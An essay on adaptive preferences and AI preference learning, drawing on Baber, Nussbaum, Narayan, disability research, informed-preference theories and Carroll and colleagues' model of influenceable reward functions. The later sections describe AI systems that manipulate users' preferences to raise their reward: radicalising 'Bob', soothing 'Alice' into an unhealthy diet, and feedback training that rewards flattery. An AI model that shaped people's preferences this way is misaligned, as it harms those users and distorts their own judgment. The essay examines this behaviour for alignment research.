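| Rank | Jayamma | Vasanti |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A better job, no frustration | A home, no beatings |
| 2 | The present job, no frustration | A home, occasional beatings |
| 3 | The present job, frustration | No home, no beatings |

Neither woman thought she could have her first choice, so each settled for her second. Vasanti was wrong, because her family broke with custom and took her back. She left her husband once she knew they would.

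Baber contrasts these women with the bank employees whom robbers held hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One hostage begged the Swedish prime minister by telephone to let her leave with her captors, and later described how a person's values change in such a situation. Baber accepts this as a real change of preference but thinks such changes are rare. The women of Andhra Pradesh never said they liked dirty water, and they asked for clean water once they had reason to think someone might bring it.

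Surveys about domestic violence are ambiguous, though they look like better evidence of adaptation. Baber cites one in which 96% of women in Rwanda said that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. A woman might answer with her own opinion or with the rule where she lives, and she may never have had cause to separate the two. In Nigeria the share of women who called beating acceptable fell from 44% to 21% between 2003 and 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Baber thinks that women who learned how people live elsewhere came to see the difference between the local rule and what is right. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a change in the women's values.

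Baber's argument about Jayamma has a similar weakness. Baber calls it speculative of Nussbaum to say that Jayamma had no sense of being wronged, but Baber's own claim that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job is also speculative, because nobody reports having offered her one. The claim is much safer for Vasanti, who got a better option and took it. Also, Baber defends informed preferences, which may differ a great deal from the choices in a dataset.

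### Bargains and bundles

Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, objects that outsiders imagine women in other cultures as either a "prisoner of patriarchy", who would throw off her veil tomorrow if she could, or a "dupe of patriarchy", who believes everything her culture tells her about the veil. The Pirzada women Narayan describes, who wear the burqa in India, are neither. They complain about the heat, tripping into drains and looking like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has deprived them of schooling and call themselves frogs in a well. But for many of them the burqa is also part of who they are, and it has practical uses, such as letting a woman who has told her husband she is going to the bazaar walk past him unrecognised on her way to the cinema.

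Narayan describes these women as bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase Kandiyoti had used earlier in *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988). Like most people in their jobs and marriages, they choose a bundle of things they want and things they don't, and they lack the power to separate the two.

A reward model that learns from the women's choices will give the burqa a single high score, which doesn't show that the women would gladly do without the heat. To learn that, the model needs choices that separate the heat from what the women value in the burqa, such as a choice between a heavy burqa and a light one. Discarding the women's choices as the product of patriarchy would remove the evidence of their attachment to the burqa as well as their complaints about it.

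Narayan also proposes a low bar for respecting a choice. The person must be a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments, and others must not have outright coerced them. Strong social pressure does not disqualify the choice, even if the person had only one morally acceptable option. Vasanti, whose husband beat her, might not pass even this test, but most women who accept an arranged marriage would.

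Narayan designed this bar to limit what the state may force people to do, with police making women unveil as the main example. A reward model that discounts a preference doesn't force anyone to do anything, so the argument only partly applies. It applies more directly when a system controls access to something people need, such as job adverts. Narayan supports policies that give women more education, employment and secure rights, because these increase their options without penalising those who keep the practice.

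### Contentment and disability

Outsiders often explain away what disabled people say about their own lives. *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* (Crawley 2022) roughly defines the bad-difference view as the view that disability makes a person worse off, and the mere-difference view as the view that it does not. Many disabled people say that they are happy and would not want to be otherwise. Defenders of the bad-difference view can reply that these people have adapted their preferences to what they can have.

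The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this reply in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and in later work. As Marsh (2019) explains in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, Barnes argues that the same reply could be made about a gay person who is happy to be gay, or a woman who is happy to be a woman. Both have had a lifetime to get used to a trait that many people once thought unfortunate, yet we do not conclude that they are deceived about their lives. Anyone who uses the reply only against disabled people must already assume that disability is bad, which is what the two sides disagree about.

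Disabled people rate their own quality of life higher than most outsiders expect. For *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The interviews were meant to explain such ratings, so the percentage is a weak guide to disabled people in general.

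Marsh also cites less positive findings. A 2011 survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, refers to a "happy majority" in its title, but 58% said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest. Research from 2007 found that long-term disability can permanently lower people's satisfaction with life, even after they have had time to adapt. These results count against the idea that disability never makes anyone worse off. But they also suggest that adaptation does not make people content with every condition, which is a reason to take their ratings seriously, whether high or low.

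Marsh doubts that the comparison with gay people and women will persuade a determined sceptic. The sceptic thinks that being blind is a misfortune and being gay is not, and so discounts only blind people's contentment. Marsh also points out that people who know only one kind of life are poorly placed to compare it with another. Someone deaf from birth can tell us whether they like their life, but may not know whether they would have liked a hearing life more, and a hearing person may not know whether they would have preferred a deaf one.

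Marsh is more persuaded by a different argument, that everyone adapts. People are not clearly much happier than they were a century ago, despite longer lives and far more wealth, and most recover their good spirits after illness and loss. If adaptation discredits a blind person's contentment, it also discredits the sceptic's. A filter that consistently discounted adapted preferences would discount nearly everybody's, and one that did so only for disabled people would need some further reason to single them out. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences gives a general reason to distrust disabled people's ratings.

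Jayamma's wage is a harder case for this argument, because few people seriously doubt that earning less for heavier work is bad. The disability debate gives us reason not to infer that people's preferences are distorted just because they are content in circumstances an outsider would hate.

### How a choice between two bad options misleads a learner

Suppose 100 women live near a kiln like Jayamma's, and each must choose between the kiln and no work. On a scale where 0 is just acceptable, the kiln is worth −2 to them and no work is worth −5. A dairy that pays men and women equally would be worth 3, but it does not hire women. Noisy rationality with β = 1 predicts these choices:

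| Option | Value to the women | Share choosing it now | Share if the dairy hired women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy | 3 | not available | 99.3% |
| Kiln | −2 | 95.3% | 0.7% |
| No work | −5 | 4.7% | 0.03% |

A conventional reward model learns only that the kiln scores 3 points more than no work. If the developer centres the scores on zero, the kiln gets 1.5 and no work gets −1.5, so it looks as if the women like the kiln. The developer could make a worse mistake by assuming that the dairy was open to them. The data would then seem to show that none of the 100 women wanted the dairy job, and the model would rank it far below the kiln. An assistant trained on this ranking would steer women away from the job that 99% of them would take.

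A learner with a correct list of the options the women had would draw no conclusion about whether they would choose to work at the dairy, because none of them had the chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that comparisons do not determine a reward model's scores outside the range of cases they cover. To find out whether the women would choose the dairy, the learner would have to ask them or see what they do when the dairy starts hiring them.

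Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that, like the learner here, wrongly assumed the best option was available to the person. The robot lost an average of 0.23 in reward if its list of options also included everything the person could really do, and 2.06 if it left some of those things out. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards a long list, and perhaps check the list with the person. At the kiln, a long list would repeat the original mistake of including the dairy, so checking with the women is the safer advice.

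Developers can also let people reject everything on offer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add such an option to the comparisons that train a language model's reward model. They set the score of rejecting everything at zero, so the score of any other option y is

$$R(y) = \log P(y) - \log P(\text{reject all})$$

If the 100 women could answer "neither is acceptable", about 12 would pick the kiln, at most 1 would pick no work, and 88 would reject both. The kiln's score would be ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2, which is its true value to them.

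Some developers already collect answers like this. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, may mark both responses as invalid, but only for egregious failures. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), a method for ranking language models, uses votes that both answers are bad to set a zero point for its scores. But Rho and Lee report that the developers of HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset, removed the examples in which annotators had rejected both responses.

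However, people's idea of what is acceptable can also adapt. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and looked only at models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, as better models appeared, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of models. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

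These voters were judging chatbots, and their options were improving. Still, as Baber would predict, their satisfaction changed with what was available while their rankings held steady. This pattern also suggests that women who had known nothing but the kiln might rarely answer "neither". Asking them to compare the kiln with a real alternative would then be more informative than asking whether the kiln is acceptable.

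### People who decline the better option

The main objection is that some people would turn down the better option even if they had it. If the dairy started hiring women and Jayamma stayed at the kiln, we could no longer say that she simply lacked the choice.

A woman who refuses the dairy job may not believe the offer. Baber notes that people who have always had a bad deal are reasonably sceptical of schemes to improve it, and compares them with American workers who demand jobs in coal mines because they doubt that anything better is coming. The woman may also be refusing what Narayan calls a bundle, in which the job comes with a long walk and hostile colleagues. A learner should therefore not treat one refusal as final. It would learn more from her response to an offer made after other women had worked at the dairy for a year, or to one that included transport.

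Some women may still refuse, even though they believe the offer and face no hidden drawbacks. If Jayamma has thought it over and endorses her choice, Bruckner would say that she has a reason to stay. Baber's theory implies that she is better off at the kiln, because it holds that people are better off with whatever they prefer. This is hard to accept if she refuses because she grew up believing that equal pay is for men. Nussbaum would say that the belief has distorted her preference.

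In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) points out, theorists who want everyone to have certain capabilities rarely want to force people to use them. Both sides would offer Jayamma the job without making her take it.

They could still disagree about what a system should learn from her refusal. Suppose 60 of the first 100 women turn the dairy down. A system that shows everyone the most popular option will stop mentioning the dairy, and the 40 in every 100 later women who would accept it will never hear of it. To keep options open, the system has to go on offering the dairy after most women have refused it. Somebody also has to decide which of the countless missing options to add. Baber would choose those highest in the women's own rankings, but their choices from a short list of bad options reveal very little about what they would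 rank highest.

### Losing a say in the data

A filter that wrongly excludes people can do them the harm that the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. Barnes applies the idea to the dismissal of what disabled people say about their own lives. An essay in the magazine The Philosopher describes a similar habit in writing about women in poor countries, where doubts about whether they can make decisions turn into doubts about whether they choose at all. A learning system could discount millions of records at once on the same grounds, and the people affected might never find out.

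Such a filter can also produce data that appear to support it. Suppose a developer had the interviews from Albrecht and Devlieger and discarded every high rating from someone with a moderate to serious disability as a product of adaptation. The share of these people reporting a good quality of life would drop from 54.3% to zero, and a model trained on the remaining interviews would predict that nobody lives well with such a disability. New interviews would not correct the model, because the filter would remove the high ratings from those too.

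*What are Adaptive Preferences?* describes a related worry about Nussbaum's approach, in which people are supposed to agree on the list of central capabilities. If only the preferences of people who already value the items count as reliable, those who disagree have no say in what goes on the list.

Taking everyone's contentment at face value is also risky. Marsh acknowledges that too rosy a view of disability could leave disabled people with fewer resources and accommodations. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* addresses this problem by distinguishing whether a preference is a good guide to someone's interests from whether it is a good guide to what others owe them. A mother in a poor household may go hungry so that her children can eat, and this may be what she most wants. An assistant that helps her plan meals could reasonably follow her preference. A system that allocates places at a clinic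 should not conclude from it that she needs less care than her husband.

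## Filtering by what people would want if informed, reflective and free

A developer may think some preferences are distorted but not want to decide what is good for other people. One solution is to let each person judge, but under better conditions than the ones they live in. Jayamma's acceptance of her wage might count only if she would still accept it after learning the facts and thinking them over. Or it might count only if she came to accept it in the right way, for instance by deciding to rather than by getting used to it without noticing. Both filters use a subjective standard, since her own attitudes determine what is good for her.

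### Informed preferences

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. A desire is rational if it survives this process or if the process would have produced it. Someone who has avoided dogs since being bitten in childhood might lose the aversion after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite. Brandt allowed only information into the process, because praise, blame and appeals to authority would have made the result depend on somebody else's values.

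The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought social policy should satisfy true preferences.

Peter Railton, another philosopher, argued that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them, free of errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make things worse, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. It matters that the informed person is choosing for their actual self, because informed people need different things from uninformed ones. An informed Jayamma would already know the law on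 equal pay and have no use for a leaflet about it, but she might want the actual Jayamma to read one.

These accounts can explain many ordinary mistakes without a list of what is good for people, and they allow two well-informed people to want different lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems could aim at informed preferences when people's preferences change through learning. A system that modelled people as reasoners with limited time could infer what they would come to want if they thought harder.

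In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises the idea as follows. People's current wishes may be confused, ignorant or self-destructive, so a superintelligent system should work out what they would want if they were wiser, better informed and had more time to deliberate. Yudkowsky also imagined them closer to their own ideals and having "grown up farther together". The system would act on the wishes they would then share.

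The conditions that go beyond information bear most on adaptation. Ideals can adapt too, so if Jayamma wishes she were more patient, bringing her closer to her ideal would make her more patient. A different upbringing would change the conditions that shaped her, which seems to be what is needed. But she and the kiln's owner could have grown up together in countless ways, and these would have produced different wishes.

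*Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects to extrapolation because its only test of a correct answer is what humanity would want, and developers would have to solve the whole extrapolation problem to apply that test. A system using it would deceive people if it concluded that idealised people would approve of well-meant deception. The paper would require honesty whatever people might want on reflection.

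### What a learner would have to find out

No dataset contains the choices of fully informed people, but researchers could collect evidence about what people choose when they are somewhat better informed. They could pick half the women at a kiln at random, tell them what the law says about equal pay, and compare their choices with those of the other half. They could arrange for some women to work for a month at a kiln with equal wages before asking what they prefer. They could also ask the same question twice, a few weeks apart, and give less weight to answers that change.

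Preference learning can add reflection more easily than experience. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses language models to hold dialogues in which people work out their values and turn them into preferences that an AI system can use. It builds on consumer research in which people gave more stable and revealing answers after considering trade-offs or other perspectives. More stable answers are useful when people have never thought about the question before, but less so when their preferences have deeply adapted to their conditions, because those preferences may already be stable, as Jayamma's acceptance of her wage was.

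Asking people about their preferences can also change those preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe eliciting a preference as an intervention in how it forms in *Constructive Alignment*. They cite the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the probabilities are the same. So a learner that informs people has to choose a wording, and the facts alone don't determine which wording is neutral.

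The learner could predict how Jayamma would respond to learning about the law on equal pay from the responses of women who had learned about it. It has no such data for people who know everything relevant to their lives, so it would have to simulate anything closer to full information. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to get at a person's "true" reward function. The learner could correct the person's feedback for every bias, but this runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. The alternative is to put the person into an ideal state and ask them, but nobody can reach that state. The philosopher Roderick Firth even required an ideal observer to be omniscient.

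Philosophers have also questioned whether the ideal makes sense. David Sobel pointed out that some ways of life feel as they do partly because the people living them don't know the alternatives, so no single adviser could know what all of them are like to live. If the adviser lived the lives in sequence, the order might affect how the adviser judged them. A woman who works first at a kiln that pays women and men equally and then at Jayamma's may judge Jayamma's more harshly than a woman who works at them in the reverse order.

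Every practical filter therefore stops short of the ideal, and the result can depend on where it stops. Suppose Jayamma accepts her wage at first, wants to protest once she learns the law, and decides against it once she learns that the foreman dismisses women who complain. Her last decision is the best informed, but a learner that recorded only that decision would infer that she had kept her original preference after learning more. In fact, she had formed a new one and learned that acting on it could lose her the job. Railton's adviser would do better, because we can ask what the adviser would want for Jayamma if protest were safe.

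### Desires that survive full information

The main objection is that a person could pass all of these tests and still have a distorted preference. Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, argues that the traditional tests, which require full information and the absence of psychosis, do not exclude what she calls deformed desires, such as women's slavish desires.

Jayamma's case shows why, because she worked alongside the better-paid men and so may not have lacked any important fact about the wage. But she did not think that her lower wage wronged her. Perhaps an informed person would have to know that it did, but then the information includes a moral claim, which Brandt meant his process to exclude. Vivid facts about other women's wages might lead her to think she was wronged, or she might conclude only that people do things differently elsewhere.

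Superson's remedy is to add a claim inspired by Kant, that the features that make a desire deformed also make it irrational to adopt for someone who appreciates her own equal worth. Jayamma's acceptance fails this test if it depends on thinking that women's work deserves less. It fails even if she would keep it after years of study, because the test depends on what she would want if she accepted that she has equal worth. Critics can object, as they do to other filters of this kind, that this hides an objective value inside a subjective test.

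One subjectivist reply is that Superson shows what could happen, but how often it happens is an empirical question. The changes of attitude in Andhra Pradesh, Benin and Nigeria may have had other causes besides information, but they suggest that people would lose many adapted attitudes in a serious version of Brandt's test, with long and vivid exposure to other ways of living.

Another reply drops the idealisation. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends the theory that welfare consists in getting what one actually desires. He argues that the supposedly defective desires, including ill-informed and badly cultivated ones, are either not really defective or defective in a way the theory can explain. For example, satisfying a desire can be good in itself but bad for the person overall, because it frustrates their other desires. Jayamma presumably wanted food, rest and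 security for her family as well as peace at work. If accepting the wage kept her from getting these, it was bad for her judged by her actual desires, without appeal to what she would want if better informed. This reply weakens as more of her desires adapt. If she has also stopped wanting rest and security, the low wage frustrates fewer of her desires.

The boldest reply a subjectivist can give is to accept that the lower wage is not bad for someone who has lived both ways, knows the facts, has nothing to fear and still prefers it. The subjectivist can still call the lower wage unjust, because what someone prefers does not settle what others owe them, as with the mother who goes hungry for her children.

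Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a different difficulty about people whose values really change. When someone learns a fact, the later preference is better informed, so we have a reason to favour it. When a person's values adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, but they may be no less informed either. A learner could estimate what the person would want with more information, and get one answer for the person before the change and another for the person after it.

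### Preferences formed in the right way

If information doesn't favour either version, the learner could look at how each preference formed. Elster contrasts the fox's unnoticed adaptation with deliberate character planning, such as a Stoic training herself to want less. Both can produce the same preference, but Elster considers only the planner's autonomous.

Elster suggested a partial test. If someone is free to do a thing and also free not to do it, then necessity cannot be the reason they want to do it. On this test, a woman's choice to work at the kiln would count for more if the dairy were also hiring women. The test works best for adaptive preferences that change back once circumstances do. If someone has never had an option, making it available may not be enough to stop its earlier absence from shaping their preferences.

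Elster also observed that unnoticed adaptation usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have, whereas character planning tends to raise their opinion of what they can have. A conventional reward model can't distinguish the two because it learns only the difference between the options' scores. Suppose a woman once valued the kiln at 0 and the dairy at 3. If she comes to despise the dairy and values it at −1, the kiln leads by 1 point. If she instead learns to love the kiln and values it at 4, it also leads by 1 point. To tell these changes apart, the learner would need both a fixed point, such as the option to reject everything, and her scores from before the change.

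Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster does not adequately explain why. He argues that adaptation works by covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation for her preference. The fox in the fable dislikes the grapes because it can't reach them, and it could hardly go on disliking them if it knew that was the reason. If a preference depends on a person not seeing where it comes from, she has not decided on it for herself. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015) connects this to welfare. Colburn calls preferences "authentic" if satisfying them makes a life go well, and argues that these are the preferences without covert explanations.

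A developer could turn Colburn's idea into an experiment in which the learner tells people the suspected explanation for their preference and checks whether they still hold it. People would need only this one fact, which is far less than full information, but the explanation must be right and they must believe it. Even then, Jayamma might reply that of course she got used to the wage, because she had no alternative, and go on accepting it. A filter based on covert influence would keep her preference, because she openly acknowledges the explanation for it.

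The philosopher L. W. Sumner held that people are well off when they are satisfied with their lives and their satisfaction is authentic, which means that it is informed and autonomous, with the judgment really being their own. Information matters if it would change how satisfied they are, given what they care about. Sumner treated people's reports as authoritative unless there is reason to think they are uninformed or lack autonomy, for instance because of oppressive conditioning. A preference learner based on this theory would use Jayamma's reports of how her life is going as well as her choices, and would treat those reports as authoritative by default. If a report were later found to be inauthentic, Sumner's test would justify discounting it but would not determine what should replace it.

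### Upbringing and other covert influences

Everyone's preferences adapt to their circumstances, so a filter that kept only the preferences people had planned to have would exclude nearly all of them, including their love of the food and music they grew up with. Colburn's test would exclude fewer, since someone can know that she likes lentils because her grandmother cooked them and still enjoy them.

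Even so, some covert influences look harmless. A man may think he admires a singer for her voice when he actually admires her because his friends do, and he might like her less if he realised this. Until then, her concerts probably do him some good. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. Colburn's supporters could answer that the test measures how far a preference is the man's own, which is one consideration among others. But a developer would then need a further argument for using the test to drop preferences from a model of welfare.

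Formation tests can also accept preferences that we would expect them to exclude. A mother in a poor village might tell her daughter to learn to want little so that she will suffer less, and the daughter might work at it for years, knowing why. Her preference can pass because she formed it through deliberate character planning rather than a covert process. David Enoch proposes asking instead whether injustice shaped the preference, which would exclude the daughter's preference but requires a standard of justice.

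All of these tests would be hard to apply in preference learning, because an ordinary record of a prompt, two answers and a choice doesn't show how the person's preferences developed. That would take interviews from before the person's circumstances changed, and someone who grew up deprived has no earlier preferences to compare. Developers could ask raters which preferences seem authentic, but research described on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people tend to see a person's bad desires as belonging less fully to the true self. If part of someone is drawn to heroin and another part resists, people usually locate the true self in the part that resists, even if the person rejects that part. Raters' labels for authenticity would then partly reflect what the raters think is good.

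### Preferences that the system can change

Both filters have to choose between versions of the same person, such as an earlier and a later one. Carroll and colleagues study this choice with a model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a single reward function. In a DR-MDP the person also has a cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ:

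$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

T gives the probability that the world moves from state s to its next state and the person from one θ to the next when the system takes action a. The same event can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times. To define success, the developer has to say whose scores count. One natural choice is to score each moment as the person would at that moment:

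$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

H is the number of steps. Replacing θ_t with the person's first cognitive state makes their earlier preferences the target, and replacing it with their last cognitive state makes their later preferences the target.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's original self rates doing nothing at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who rates doing nothing at −100 and being shown more conspiracy theories at 100. If the system then stops, he goes back to his original self.

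Take three steps, starting from the original Bob. If the system does nothing, he scores each step 10, which makes 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, he scores the first step −100, then changes and scores the other two 100 each, so the real-time total is 100. By his original standards the three steps are worth −300, and by his final standards 300. Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets, which give these totals:

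| Target | Whose scores count | Do nothing | Influence every time | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 | Influences him |
| Final | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 | Influences him |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as they would have been without the system | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, if his preferences develop as they would have without the system | 30 | Not allowed | Nothing |
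| Myopic | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | 10 | −100 | Nothing |
| Privileged | Those of one Bob, whom the developer picks | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob's, each with a veto | Allowed | Not allowed | Nothing |

Over H steps, the real-time total is 100H − 200 for influencing Bob and 10H for doing nothing. With only two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system would leave him alone. With three or more, influencing him gives the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher average score after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, it will change them when its horizon is long enough.

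A system that maximises satisfaction over a long period may create adaptive preferences as well as satisfy them. People who expect little are often easy to please, so the system may do well by lowering their expectations. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than nagging her does, and Alice ends up truly content with her unhealthy diet.

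Several targets that protect Bob give bad results in other cases. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step scores −10 points by his new standards. The natural-shifts target does the same, because Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet if left alone. A myopic news feed serves clickbait, which people enjoy now but which makes them distrust the feed later. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, the initial-preferences target would have kept him one.

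Constrained real-time scoring and ParetoUD avoid these failures, mostly by doing nothing. ParetoUD allows a policy π only if every version of the person thinks it at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

EU_θ is the total score that version θ expects from the policy, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after. They conclude that all eight targets either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use.

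Under simplifying assumptions, current training methods resemble the riskier targets. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time scoring. Standard training on human feedback is close to the final target, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

The examples are small, and the researchers chose the numbers. If the conspiracy theorist gave 5 points instead of 100 to seeing more conspiracy theories, showing them would never be the best choice, however long the horizon. The totals also assume that we can add the points of one version of the person to those of another, which philosophers and economists dispute. But the examples are meant only to show that each target can fail, and they do so even though the system knows every reward function exactly, so better inference would not remove the problem.

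### The same numbers at the kiln

Now suppose an assistant can urge a woman at the kiln to claim equal pay. While she is used to her wage, she gives silence 10 points and urging −100. Once urged, she feels entitled to more, and gives silence −100 and urging 100. If the assistant stops, she gets used to the wage again. These scores are the same as Bob's, so the table is the same. An assistant that optimizes the targets that protect Bob from conspiracy theories would therefore say nothing about her pay. If it optimized the real-time or final target instead, it would help her claim equal pay, but it would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

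Carroll and colleagues make this point with a personal trainer. Diana is tired and does not want the trainer to nudge her, but once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her every time. Many people would side with Diana after she has exercised and with the original Bob, but no target based only on the numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves things out and that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that developers could collect all the relevant information in practice.

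A subjectivist could add a requirement that preferences be informed. Bob's original self might be better informed than the conspiracy theorist, and the woman who feels entitled to equal pay might be better informed than the one who doesn't. If so, the filter would pick Bob's earlier self and the woman's later self for the same reason. In the DR-MDP, this amounts to a privileged target, which is how Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition. The filter works when the change came from information, such as a false story about vaccines or an unfamiliar wage law. It does not help when both selves know the same facts and weigh them differently.

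ParetoUD is the safest option for someone who distrusts all such judgments, but it gives the adapted self a veto. It would still permit help that both selves prefer to silence. If the woman asked for a short answer about wage law, and the self that has got used to her wage gave it 12 points while the self that feels entitled gave it 20, the assistant could provide it. The assistant could not raise the subject unprompted if her adapted self would rather it didn't.

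To predict what she would want later, the learner could study other people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it could use data from a large and varied group to learn people's reward functions and how these change, if people in the same cognitive state evaluate things and change in the same way. Women who had left the kiln could then provide evidence about what those still there might come to want. But the women who left may have been different to begin with, and the learner would still have to decide whether to trust later preferences more than earlier ones.

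### Governing how preferences change

To address this problem, Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how preferences change. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. Their model tracks people's beliefs separately. It also tracks how designers set up the interaction, which can change what people want whatever the algorithm does. The system estimates the person's well-being and tries to improve it, but only by means that satisfy five constraints, called meta-preferences. Their notion of well-being includes objective dimensions of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, so the proposal is not purely subjective.

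Under *inner coherence*, the system must keep the total conflict between the person's layers below a limit. This would stop an assistant from encouraging a craving that undermines someone's deeper commitments. It could also stop an assistant from unsettling Jayamma, whose wants, goals and sense of her place may have been consistent with one another. A strict limit might even have ruled out the programme in Andhra Pradesh, because the programme made the women more discontented.

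*Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person would regret the outcome when judging it from their preferences at the end. It resembles the final target in the DR-MDP and has the same weakness, since a person whom the system has won over will have few regrets. *Bounded influence* is meant to prevent that. It compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have had under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference and the size of any single change:

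$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B$$

Here π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline, d measures how far apart two sets of preferences are, and B is the influence budget.

*Epistemic integrity* requires that the system not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences, and the system may help to correct them where there is reliable evidence. Kanwal and Tran cite earlier research in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what the students wanted from it. The constraint covers factual error but not moral disagreement, so an assistant could correct Jayamma if she thought the law allowed the wage gap, but not if she thought that men deserved more. Finally, *empowerment under uncertainty* requires a system that is unsure what someone wants to keep their future options open, including their ability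 to develop different wants. This constraint seems the most useful for adaptation, because an assistant could tell women about the dairy without first deciding that they ought to prefer it.

This is still a sketch, which Kanwal and Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026 without experiments. They leave open how to measure conflict or distance between preferences and how large each limit should be. The constraints can also work against each other. Correcting a woman's beliefs about the law may use up the influence budget, and keeping her options open may increase the conflict between what she does and what she wants.

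The choice of baseline matters most for people in Jayamma's position. If the baseline is what she would want without the system, bounded influence preserves her adapted preferences along with all her others. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline suits the aim of limiting manipulation but is not enough where preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Intervention may then be necessary, they say, to preserve a person's agency. For education, they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline. At the kiln, a developer could use the preferences women would form if the pay were equal, but the developer would again have to decide which conditions set the standard. Kanwal and Tran agree that the model cannot make that decision, and that developers need further normative commitments about which changes count as improvements.

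## Filtering by what a society, a role or an agreement endorses

When a person's own attitudes don't show which of her preferences to trust, a developer could use shared standards. A filter might discount Jayamma's acceptance of her wage because her community would reject the wage, because a good adviser would not simply accept it, or because it conflicts with principles that everyone affected had fairly agreed on. A developer can use such relative standards without a theory of what is good for people in general, but these standards can conflict with one another. The kiln's custom supports the lower wage, while a fair agreement would probably forbid it.

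### The case for each standard

Gabriel gives a practical reason to follow a community's moral beliefs: shared values help people cooperate and live together. An outsider who ignores those values can also do harm. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes automated moderators that enforce a seemingly protective rule against slurs and ban minority users who have reclaimed those words, without accounting for what the words mean in that community.

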